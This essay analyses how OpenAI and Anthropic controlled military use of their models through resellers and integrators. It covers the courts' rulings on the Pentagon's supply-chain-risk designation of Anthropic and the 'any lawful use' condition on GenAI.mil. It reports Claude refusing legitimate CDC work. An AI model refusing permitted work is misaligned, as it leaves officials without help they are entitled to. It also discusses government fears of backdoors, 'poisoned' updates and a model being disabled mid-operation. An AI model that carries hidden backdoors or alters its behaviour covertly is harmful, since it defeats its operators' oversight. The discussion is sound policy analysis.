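The parties also did little to hide the arrangement. Microsoft announced the service on its blog, and a Pentagon official told a news agency about the planned experiments. It is unclear whether OpenAI's ban covered the experiments, because the policy gave "military and warfare" as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm, and summarizing research papers carries little such risk.

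The evidence therefore better supports the view that the ban never applied to sales through Microsoft. This isn't certain, because it relies heavily on statements by Microsoft, which had an interest in making them. Only the license between the two companies could settle the matter. But anyone who read OpenAI's policy in 2023 would have wrongly concluded that the US military could not use GPT-4.

OpenAI may have been unable to make Microsoft apply the ban, or it may not have tried. There is no public sign that OpenAI asked and Microsoft refused. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor, with a reported $13 billion in the company, which gave it far more influence than an ordinary reseller would have. The case therefore does not show that developers in general cannot control what a reseller's customers do.

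### The end of the ban and the Africa Command purchase

On January 10, 2024, OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from the uses its policy prohibited. It kept a prohibition on using its services to harm people or to develop or use weapons. OpenAI said it rewrote the policy to make it clearer, but a spokesperson told The Intercept that the company also wanted to pursue certain national security projects, including a plan to create cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The spokesperson declined to say whether the remaining prohibition on harm covered all military use.

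OpenAI told The Washington Times (2024) that it had not been clear whether the old wording permitted work like its DARPA project. The project was OpenAI's own, with no reseller involved, so the ban's limits were vague even where OpenAI had full control over whether to go ahead.

The new policy brought OpenAI's public position closer to what Microsoft was already selling, but it did not change how OpenAI's rules applied to Microsoft's customers.

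US Africa Command, which oversees American military operations across most of Africa, became one of those customers later in 2024. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces*, published that October, is based on a procurement document dated September 30, in which the command explained why it wanted to buy Azure cloud services directly from Microsoft without considering other suppliers. The command named "OpenAI tools" among the features it considered essential, and warned that without Microsoft's AI services it would struggle to analyze large amounts of data and might make decisions more slowly. The Pentagon's information systems agency approved the purchase, worth less than $15 million.

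OpenAI responded that it "does not have a partnership with US Africa Command" and referred questions to Microsoft. That was probably accurate. The command had declared OpenAI's tools essential to its mission, but OpenAI had no contract with it under which to ask what the tools were for. The document contains little detail about their intended use, so it confirms that a command that runs military operations bought the tools, but not that it used the models in any operation.

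The command also claimed that Azure was the only cloud service able to meet its needs. This is weak evidence that switching would have been expensive, because the document was meant to justify skipping a competition, which gave the command a reason to stress how much it needed Microsoft. The command was also comparing cloud companies, and there is no sign that it tested GPT-4 against another model.

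By then, OpenAI's models were also reaching the military through more than one intermediary. *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that Microsoft and Palantir agreed in August 2024 to offer GPT-4 and other services to defense and intelligence agencies for classified work. With two companies between OpenAI and the agency, outsiders may not learn whose model the agency is using. Lazzaro cites a count of 83 active Pentagon contracts for generative AI. None listed OpenAI as a contractor, but its models could have been supplied under a contract held mainly by another company.

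OpenAI has since added a rule about such intermediaries to its public policy. By then it had also made an agreement directly with the Pentagon, which OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, customers need OpenAI's approval to use its services for national security purposes. A company also needs approval to run a platform that gives others direct access to OpenAI's models, but not if it only builds a model into the features of an application. A product like Palantir's AIP is hard to classify because it is a set of applications but also lets customers choose among models.

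OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) states that existing agreements continue to apply, including any permissions they contain. If Microsoft's license already lets it sell OpenAI's models to the military on its own terms, the new policy would not take that right away.

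## Claude inside Palantir's Maven: what Anthropic could control

OpenAI's military ban probably never applied to agencies that bought its models from Microsoft. Anthropic did better with its restrictions on Claude, because the companies that supplied the model to the Pentagon had agreed to them. But Anthropic could not see whether military users followed the restrictions and had no technical means of stopping anyone who broke them. Its control over Claude became a central issue in its two lawsuits against the Pentagon, so the public record on this arrangement is unusually detailed.

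### How Claude reached classified users

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. That November, Anthropic, Palantir and AWS announced a partnership to offer them the model through Palantir's software on Amazon's cloud. The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations the same year, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

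The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, the version for national security users, through Anthropic's partner platforms since March 2025. Other defense contractors sold the government products that contained Claude or that they had built with its help. Claude was therefore in military systems that Anthropic itself had not sold to the Pentagon.

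One of these systems was the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for military intelligence analysis and targeting. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that Claude was generating proposed targets inside Maven during the 2026 campaign in Iran. Little else is public about how Claude was used in Maven.

A person presumably still had to approve a proposed target. In the example of autonomous use that the D.C. Circuit quotes, the model itself identifies an object as a target, determines that it meets the criteria for an attack, and launches the weapon. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare covered that kind of use, but probably not the reported work in Iran. In February 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation.

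An outsider would find it hard to tell when a use had crossed that line. Suppose Claude proposes 50 targets and an officer approves all of them within a few minutes. To judge whether the officer really made the decisions, someone would need to know how long each one took and what other information the officer had. Palantir's logs might contain some of this, but Anthropic would have no records to check.

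### What was left of Anthropic's protections

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude in three ways. It trains the model to follow human values and intentions, it runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes block it, and it requires users to accept a usage policy. The district court found that only some of these protections applied to Claude Gov.

Claude's training remained in place, although Anthropic tailored Claude Gov to government users, so it may refuse less than the commercial version. The only real-time safeguard left was the monitor that records risk scores but cannot intervene. The Pentagon or a platform partner might have used the scores to check on its own staff, but Anthropic could not read them.

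The court called the usage policy, with its two remaining bans, "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. If an analyst had asked Claude Gov to search Americans' location data for suspicious patterns, the monitor would at most have recorded a high score. If the model did not refuse, only an analyst, supervisor or lawyer who knew of the ban and obeyed it could have stopped the search.

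The court also found that Anthropic had no "direct visibility" into how the Pentagon used Claude. The company could still learn about that use indirectly, from partners, customers or the press. Anthropic said that, outside the negotiations over usage restrictions, all the feedback from its government customers was positive and concerned Claude's performance. Feedback of that kind would not expose a breach.

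Most of these findings come from sworn statements by Anthropic executives. The company had an interest in playing down its control, since the Pentagon's case against it depended on that control. The technical account is probably still sound, because the Pentagon runs the systems and offered no evidence to contradict the statements. Its lawyers even relied on one of the statements to describe how the Pentagon tests new models.

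### Training, updates and withdrawal

Anthropic had the most influence before it delivered a model, because it could change a deployed model only by training a replacement. It gives each new version to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract with the government. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test the new version's security and try it on prompts that imitate real work, comparing its answers with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise the tests. The new version goes into operation only if the Pentagon approves it.

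Training lets Anthropic influence what every copy of Claude tends to refuse, but is poorly suited to enforcing a rule about surveillance. A request to find patterns in a table of phone records may not show whose records they are or how the government got them. A model trained to refuse all such requests would also refuse foreign intelligence analysis, which Anthropic allowed. This may be one reason the company relied on contract terms for its two remaining restrictions.

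Anthropic could also decide whether to supply a new version of Claude. How much leverage this gives it depends on how quickly the old version falls behind and how easily the customer can switch to another developer's model. A customer that can switch easily loses little if Anthropic withholds an update, but one whose workflows depend on Claude has to keep an aging model or rebuild those workflows.

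Anthropic could end its contracts, but it could not shut down a deployed model. The copies on the Pentagon's systems would presumably have kept working until someone removed them. Continued use might have broken an agreement, but Anthropic would have had to go to court to enforce it.

The government also threatened to prevent Anthropic from leaving on its own terms. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth warned that the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Three days later, Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out. Amodei had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so neither threat was tested.

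### The refusals at the CDC

Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025 are the best-documented example of Anthropic's training hindering a government user. The district court did not describe the prompts that Claude refused. A plausible but unconfirmed explanation is that questions about dangerous pathogens resembled requests for help with biological weapons, which Anthropic trains the model to reject.

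Anthropic and its partners took some time to find a workaround. In emails with the Pentagon that began in December 2025, Anthropic described the issue as "almost resolved".

There is no sign that anyone at Anthropic decided to block the CDC. The company had trained general rules into its commercial model, and those rules did not suit the agency. The district court attributed the refusals to the CDC's use of that model instead of Claude Gov, so the refusals are weak evidence of how often Claude refused military requests.

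The government's lawyers nevertheless cited the episode repeatedly. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion", presumably referring to the CDC. The district court stressed that nothing in the record indicated that the CDC considered the limits malicious or even negligent. Both descriptions are fair, since the refusals are good evidence that Claude may fail to do what an official asks but no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage it.

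### One model under several contracts

At least three agreements could affect an analyst's use of Claude in Maven: Palantir's contract with the Pentagon, Anthropic's contract with Palantir, and Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon's AI office. Tillipman argues that because an integrator spreads rights and restrictions over several layers of contracts, the developer's direct agreement with the government may not determine how the model is used in the field. The terms that do may be in the developer's commercial contract with the integrator, which can give the developer different rights and less leverage.

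If an analyst used Maven for something Anthropic prohibited, Anthropic's options would depend on whether its direct agreement with the Pentagon covered Maven, which it might not. If it did, Anthropic would have only the remedies it had negotiated, because the deal was an "other transaction" agreement. If it didn't, Anthropic would depend on Palantir to confront the Pentagon, its own customer, and Palantir could insist on the ban only if its Pentagon contract included it.

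Anthropic is known to have questioned a use in the field only once, and that case involved this chain. On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports, included in the court record, that Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor had made the Pentagon doubt whether the company would let its software keep working.

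It is unclear what the executive asked, though the question might have been about legality, morality or simply whether Claude could do the job. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company did not object to the use. Michael himself wrote that Anthropic's contract with the prime contractor clearly permitted it. All sides seem to have agreed in the end that the use was allowed, but the Pentagon still held the question against Anthropic. That reaction would discourage other developers from asking, even though a developer that cannot see prompts has few other ways to find out how the military is using its model.

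The layers of contracts also made it harder for the Pentagon to remove Anthropic from its supply chain. It could stop buying directly from the company, but its contractors might still have Claude in their products. In the district court, the Pentagon argued that its ordinary purchasing powers would not adequately address the risk from Anthropic as a subcontractor. Judge Rita Lin replied that Michael's memo had not mentioned this problem and that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred. The D.C. Circuit majority was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. According to Bot Mutiny, it accepted that a "granular inquiry" into each prime contractor's uses of Claude would bring delay, expense and uncertainty.

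### The district court's ruling

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The district court ruled on the designation under the older law, section 3252, which Congress passed after concerns about attacks on military computer systems. It also ruled on Trump's order to federal agencies and on Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for that order.

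Michael made the technical case for the designation in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors (secret means of access to a system).

The government abandoned much of this argument during the case. On March 17, 2026, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers eventually said that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern" and that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might deliver a secretly "poisoned" update.

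Lin found little support for that fear, because the Pentagon ran its own tests and could decide when to install a new version. The Pentagon had also audited the existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but the government did not claim to have found any. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, which left only the argument that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic.

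Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function "or otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as a law against covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly and argued for them in negotiations. She concluded that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking difficult questions or insisting on contract terms.

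Lin also thought that officials who really feared sabotage would not have acted as the government did. Hegseth had considered using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with uses in cybersecurity. The email is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage because it concerned the same contract that had supposedly revealed the danger. The other actions are easier to explain, since an official could distrust a company and still want its best product.

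### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic (2026) distinguished the section 3252 case from its challenge to the other designation, which Hegseth issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under that law go directly to the D.C. Circuit. The law's definition of supply chain risk covers "any person", not only an adversary, and includes the risk that this person may "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use.

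Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind, but the majority disagreed. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, explains that the judges relied on neutral definitions, taking "manipulate" to mean skillfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" to mean decline to grant or allow.

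The rest of the argument follows from those definitions. Anthropic controls Claude's behavior through training, and some of that training makes Claude decline tasks. When Claude declines a task, the user loses a function, so the risk that the law describes is present. The majority said it had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were "noble", but considered them irrelevant.

Anthropic objected that it had no backdoor or remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny, the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior with each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber". The judges did not need to find that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a conservative think tank, had argued similarly in the only outside brief supporting the government that a supplier's ability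 to withhold or alter critical technology can create an operational risk even without any intent to sabotage.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the law. In the statute, "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded from this list and the law's history that "manipulate" covers only deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had been "honest and upfront" about its restrictions, so in her view the law did not apply to it.

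Henderson also warned that the majority's reading would affect other developers. Under that reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable is certain to "manipulate" its product, so the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same designation.

The wording of the 2018 law partly supports both sides. Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", which suggests it wanted a broader rule. But the majority's definition of "manipulate" covers almost everything a developer does when it trains a model, and it is hard to see why Congress would then have listed sabotage separately. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

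The majority's reading could apply to developers with more technical control than Anthropic had. A company that runs its own classifiers around a deployed model could block a request during an operation, which Anthropic could not do. If that company refused the Pentagon's terms, the argument against it would be stronger than the one against Anthropic.

### Where the two courts disagree

The courts reached opposite results but applied different laws, so their rulings conflict less than they appear to. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with the district court's conclusions under section 3252.

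| Issue | District court | D.C. Circuit majority | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to deployed models | Anthropic had none | Relied on control over new versions instead | None on the facts |
| Definition of supply chain risk | Covert acts by an adversary | Manipulation by any person, whatever the motive | Law: two statutes |
| Past refusals | Innocent, and no sign of sabotage | A reason to doubt that Claude would perform | Weight of the evidence |
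| Less drastic measures | No evidence that the Pentagon considered any | A clean break was justified | Mostly deference |
| Notice to Anthropic | Had to come before the exclusion | Could come afterwards | Law, and whether the matter was urgent |
| Question about the military operation | A question with no further action | A dispute that left the Pentagon uncertain | Partly fact |
| Reason for the exclusion | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term | Fact |

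Both laws require the Pentagon to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Lin looked for evidence that officials had considered alternatives and found only standard phrases. The D.C. Circuit majority differed with her on this requirement because it deferred more to the Pentagon's judgment on national security. All three judges on the D.C. Circuit panel, including Henderson, had taken a similar approach on April 8, when they refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. According to the D.C. Circuit case record, they contrasted a limited financial risk to one company with "judicial management" of the military's AI supply during a war.

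Lin and the majority disagreed about notice partly because they disagreed about how urgent the exclusion was. Lin saw no emergency, and thought an earlier hearing could have corrected the Pentagon's mistaken belief that Anthropic had access to deployed models. The majority accepted that the Pentagon needed to act quickly. It added that the late notice had not harmed Anthropic, because the company later submitted its objections and Hegseth rejected them on June 3. Anthropic had questioned the urgency, pointing out that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months.

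The clearest factual disagreement is over why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding without reprisal from the Pentagon. When Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only after Anthropic rejected the "all lawful uses" term, and the majority concluded that this rejection caused the exclusion.

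Lin used the same history to reach the opposite conclusion, that Anthropic's usage restrictions alone had not caused the exclusion. The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon granted the company security clearances and praised its work. Officials first mentioned a supply chain risk after the dispute had become public.

The timing cannot settle this, because Anthropic's final refusal on February 26 was also a public statement. Michael's memo is more useful and includes both explanations. He wrote that the risk increased when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when the company became more hostile "through the press". Lin also had a strong argument that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the supposed danger, because the government told her that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights.

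Both motives probably played a part, and if so, it matters a great deal which side bears the burden of proof. Lin required the government to show that it would have taken the same actions without Anthropic's public criticism, which it failed to do. But the D.C. Circuit majority expected Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion.

The courts also differ over how much influence Anthropic had through future versions of Claude. Lin thought the Pentagon was protected because it could test a new version and decline to install it. The majority thought this was unrealistic because the military could not stay with an old model indefinitely. Neither point is wrong, but both leave out that the Pentagon could take its next model from another developer. Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24 that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". If it could easily have switched to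 one of them, controlling the next version of Claude gave Anthropic very little power over the military.

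## GenAI.mil and the "any lawful use" condition

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began in talks about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir run their own platforms and sell the government access to them. On GenAI.mil the government is both owner and customer, so a developer that wants to reach the portal's three million potential users has to accept the Pentagon's terms. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that those terms included permission for any lawful use.

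### From one assistant to three

GenAI.mil opened on December 9, 2025, with only Google's Gemini for Government. The Pentagon promised more models in its press release, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), and gave the portal's security level as Impact Level 5, the highest for sensitive unclassified data. Officials said at the time that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

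GenAI.mil launched abruptly, with a pop-up on employees' screens reading "I want YOU to use AI." People in at least one Army office wondered whether a hacker had put it there (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Hegseth then told the whole workforce to log in and use AI every day.

Backed by that order, the portal grew quickly. It had more than one million users after two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) put the number at 1.2 million in late April, and by August 31 the Pentagon counted 1.7 million. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said on September 22 that about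 500,000 of those users used it nearly every day.

A higher number appeared almost immediately in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), which attributes it to a top Pentagon official. A weekly count cannot exceed the number of people who have ever used the portal, so the two officials either used figures from different dates or counted users differently. Mazol may have repeated the August total, or the newer figure may count the same person once for each assistant they used.

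The other models took much longer to arrive than officials had suggested.

| Model | Announced for the portal | Expected | Available | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | December 9, 2025 | The same day | December 9, 2025 | None |
| Grok | December 22, 2025 | January 2026 | August 31, 2026 | 252 days |
| ChatGPT | February 9, 2026 | Early July 2026 | August 31, 2026 | 203 days |
| Claude | December 2025, as a later addition | "Soon" | Never | n/a |

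Hegseth gave the date for Grok, saying in January that it would "go live later this month", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform* explains that the July date for ChatGPT came from an OpenAI official and depended on certification at Impact Level 5. Work on a version of ChatGPT for controlled information began only in February, so building and certifying it presumably took most of the 203 days.

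Google added two newer Gemini models to GenAI.mil in April (Salcedo, 2026, *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*), months before its competitors' models became available there. When ChatGPT arrived, it ran on GPT-5.4 Terra, although OpenAI already had GPT-5.6 Terra and promised to add it soon.

Approval was therefore the hard part of adding a supplier, even though the government owned the portal and wanted many models on it. For almost nine months, Gemini was the only commercial model available there. The portal also remained limited to unclassified work, although Mazol said the Pentagon planned to offer the leading models on its secret and top secret networks too.

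### The talks with Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's place on GenAI.mil in fall 2025. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the Pentagon, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

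These two bans had little to do with the work most people do on the portal. The uses OpenAI lists for its own version are tasks such as summarizing policy documents, reviewing contracts and preparing compliance checklists, which don't involve autonomous weapons. Surveillance is a more realistic concern, because unclassified records can contain a great deal of information about Americans. But the Pentagon already used Claude on classified networks under both restrictions, so the talks about the portal were a chance for it to demand new terms for Claude in general.

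Between December 4, 2025, and March 4, 2026, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. Many of Amodei's arguments concerned what Claude could safely do. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. In January he told Michael that Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of how the models fail and was not trying to second-guess military operations.

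Anthropic also objected on principle, telling the court that supplying Claude without these limits would contradict its founders' purpose in creating the company. Test results could eventually resolve the objection about reliability but not this one, so the Pentagon could doubt that better models would ever end the disagreement.

At the meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He added that none of the Pentagon's many other vendors had raised such concerns, and that they "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses.

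Hegseth was right that other suppliers would sign, but few of their products were ready. On the day he spoke, Gemini was the only commercial model on GenAI.mil, and Grok and ChatGPT were still six months away. Michael later conceded that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", meaning Claude, and called that a mistake, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Switching was still difficult, but the Pentagon could threaten to leave Anthropic because it was willing to accept that difficulty.

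### What the other developers accepted

*How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Google and xAI agreed to the "any lawful use" condition before OpenAI did and removed some restrictions from their models. OpenAI also accepted the condition but kept ChatGPT's standard guardrails, so the model could still refuse some requests by default. Albergotti relied on people briefed on the talks, and none of the companies responded to his questions.

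If Albergotti's sources are right, Google and xAI gave up more control than OpenAI did, because they loosened both their contractual limits and the limits in their models, while OpenAI loosened only its contractual limits.

OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) is harder to interpret. It promises safeguards in the model and the platform "supporting all lawful uses". A safeguard that blocks a lawful request does not support all lawful uses, so OpenAI must have either expected no such conflicts or been ready to adjust the safeguards when they arose. Conflicts would probably be rare in office work on unclassified documents. They matter more on classified networks, for which OpenAI later negotiated a separate agreement.

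OpenAI spent months considering whether its employees would accept the deal. Some of them thought the company should take part so that Grok would not gain an advantage. This competition strengthened the Pentagon's position, because a developer that refused the clause would leave a very large user base to its rivals. Google accepted early and was the only developer serving those users until the end of August.

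### The January 2026 strategy memo

Hegseth made the condition general policy in a memo on January 9, 2026, several months after the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to accept it. A paragraph near the end of the memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), gives the official in charge of acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to add standard "any lawful use" language to any contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services.

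The same paragraph instructs the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that could get in the way of lawful military work. A usage policy that forbids only illegal acts would meet this requirement, but Anthropic's two bans would not unless every use they covered was already unlawful. The memo does not define "lawful" or name anyone to decide doubtful cases. The Pentagon's own lawyers would presumably make the first decision.

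The instruction covers contracts with intermediaries as well as with developers. If an integrator has promised a developer that it will pass on a ban on surveillance, and then signs a Pentagon contract with the new clause, it cannot keep both promises. It has to persuade the developer to drop the ban or leave that developer's model out of the product. Flow-down normally passes a developer's restrictions on to the government, but here the integrator would be passing the government's terms back to the developer. The memo does not say whether officials must add the clause to existing contracts.

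Two other parts of the memo concern replacing models. Under "AI Model Parity", Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's AI office to have suppliers' latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion in future purchases. In a passage on modular architectures, he demanded "component replacement at commercial velocity". Managers who buy AI systems must make suppliers publish interfaces and documentation good enough for another company to connect its product without the main contractor's help.

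These rules are aimed at vendor lock, though the memo never uses the term. For a system like Maven, the rule on interfaces would let a developer connect a new model even if Palantir did not cooperate. That would make connecting the model easier but would not reduce the other burdens of switching.

The 30-day rule could help more, though indirectly, because it gives teams a reason to keep test cases that they can also use to judge another developer's model. However, the memo lists testing, certification and security authorization among the processes that may produce "blockers", and it creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Teams that meet the deadline by testing less will know less about how the next model differs from the last.

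Nothing on GenAI.mil in 2026 suggests that a new supplier could realistically meet the 30-day rule. It is easier to meet for a company already on the portal, as Google was when it added its April models.

### Three assistants and the claim about vendor lock

When the Department of War added Grok to the portal, it announced that the addition was "eliminating vendor lock". Vendor lock means that leaving a supplier costs so much that the customer stays even when a better product is available. An unnamed official told DefenseScoop more cautiously that the Pentagon would "continue to build an architecture" that prevents it.

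The claim is largely fair for people who type questions into a chat window. The portal offers Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT side by side, so a user can get "a first, second and third opinion" (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). One official told Nextgov that Gemini was good for searching and ChatGPT for working with text (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). If the Pentagon removed one of the three, that model's users would lose their saved projects, but most could continue the same day with another.

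Software that processes a model's answers can't adjust to a change in their layout the way a person can. Suppose a supply office receives 300 maintenance reports every night. A clerk who pastes one into a chat window and copies the part number into an order form can still find the number if a different model puts it at the end of its answer instead of the beginning. But if a program sends all 300 reports to the model and copies the first item of each answer into the ordering system, the same change could produce 300 wrong orders before anyone looked at them.

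The clerk in this invented example adapts to a new model without noticing. In an automated workflow, programmers have to do that work in advance. Easy switching between chat windows therefore shows that people are adaptable, but it is weak evidence of how much work it takes to replace a model inside a program.

It is also unclear how much automation the portal permits. In September 2026, an official who used GenAI.mil told Vincent that it had no API access, so other software could not send requests to its models. The official also said "I can't build agents" and complained that the portal could not work inside an email inbox. The official paid for Claude at home and claimed to do in 20 minutes there what took four hours on government systems.

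The remark about agents conflicts with the Pentagon's own figures. In March, Google added Agent Designer, a tool that lets people without programming skills build AI assistants for multi-step tasks. By mid-April, Pentagon staff had used it to make more than 103,000 agents, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). In June, the Department of War wrote of "hundreds of thousands" of agents. A photograph with Vincent's own article shows a July session in Hawaii where the GenAI.mil team trained sailors to build agents.

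The official was probably thinking of more independent agents that can act in other programs, such as an inbox, without someone opening the portal first, or may not have known about the tool. The complaint about API access is more credible than the one about agents because nothing the Pentagon has announced contradicts it. There is no public sign that the Pentagon has added API access since. Later that month, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it was considering a new approach to integrating agents, but did not describe the change.

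Agent Designer, which is part of Gemini for Government rather than the portal as a whole (Kelly, 2026), creates a new form of dependence. The portal's version of ChatGPT has customizable assistants called custom GPTs, and Grok has "playbooks", which store procedures for reuse. An office that wanted to move an agent from Gemini to ChatGPT would presumably have to rebuild it, reload its documents and check its answers. With three suppliers on the portal, the Pentagon could become partly locked in to each of them.

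So far this dependence is probably limited. Breaking Defense reported 1.1 million sessions with agents by mid-April, or about 11 per agent on average. Some popular agents accounted for thousands of sessions, so most of the others must have been used very little. If Gemini left the portal, the Pentagon might need to rebuild only the few hundred or few thousand agents people relied on. Many of those agents draft routine documents for a person to review, so a poor answer would waste time but rarely do serious damage.

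"Eliminating" is still too strong a word, because although the Pentagon has given its chat users real alternatives, it has not published any test of moving a working agent from one supplier to another. Google's tool also had no competition on the portal for more than five months, and the offices that started building agents during that time have a reason to stay with it.

### The case for the condition

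The main argument for the clause is that elected governments, rather than their suppliers, should set military policy. Voters choose the president, Congress passes the laws on surveillance and war, and courts can review whether officials obey them. If usage policies governed the military, the rules would vary with the model an office used, and unelected executives at a company like Anthropic could change them without consulting anyone outside it. Trump made a cruder version of this argument when he accused Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon obey its terms of service "instead of our Constitution".

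Albergotti argues that AI companies are unlikely to accept blame for the outcome of a military operation. Officers and officials will have to answer for it, so he expects them to decide how the military uses the technology. He also doubts that a developer could reliably enforce its limits, because the software is too general to rule out every misuse.

A vague restriction can also cause practical problems. "Mass surveillance" has no obvious numerical threshold, and a commander may not want to discover during an operation that a supplier reads the term more broadly than military lawyers do. An "any lawful use" condition gives the commander only one set of rules to consult.

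These arguments are most persuasive against a supplier that judges operations one at a time, and weaker against two fixed bans that the Pentagon knew about before it signed. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never tried to limit the use of its technology ad hoc. A government that dislikes a supplier's fixed terms can decline to buy, and the district court considered it undisputed that the Pentagon may choose its AI vendors freely. The argument from democracy therefore justifies making the clause a condition of purchase, but not punishing a company that refuses it.

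Michael argued that a military that relies on one developer could end up with an inferior product, even if the two never have a dispute, because the leading model may change every month. A standard clause makes it easier to switch models because the Pentagon's lawyers have much less to check when every supplier has accepted the same terms.

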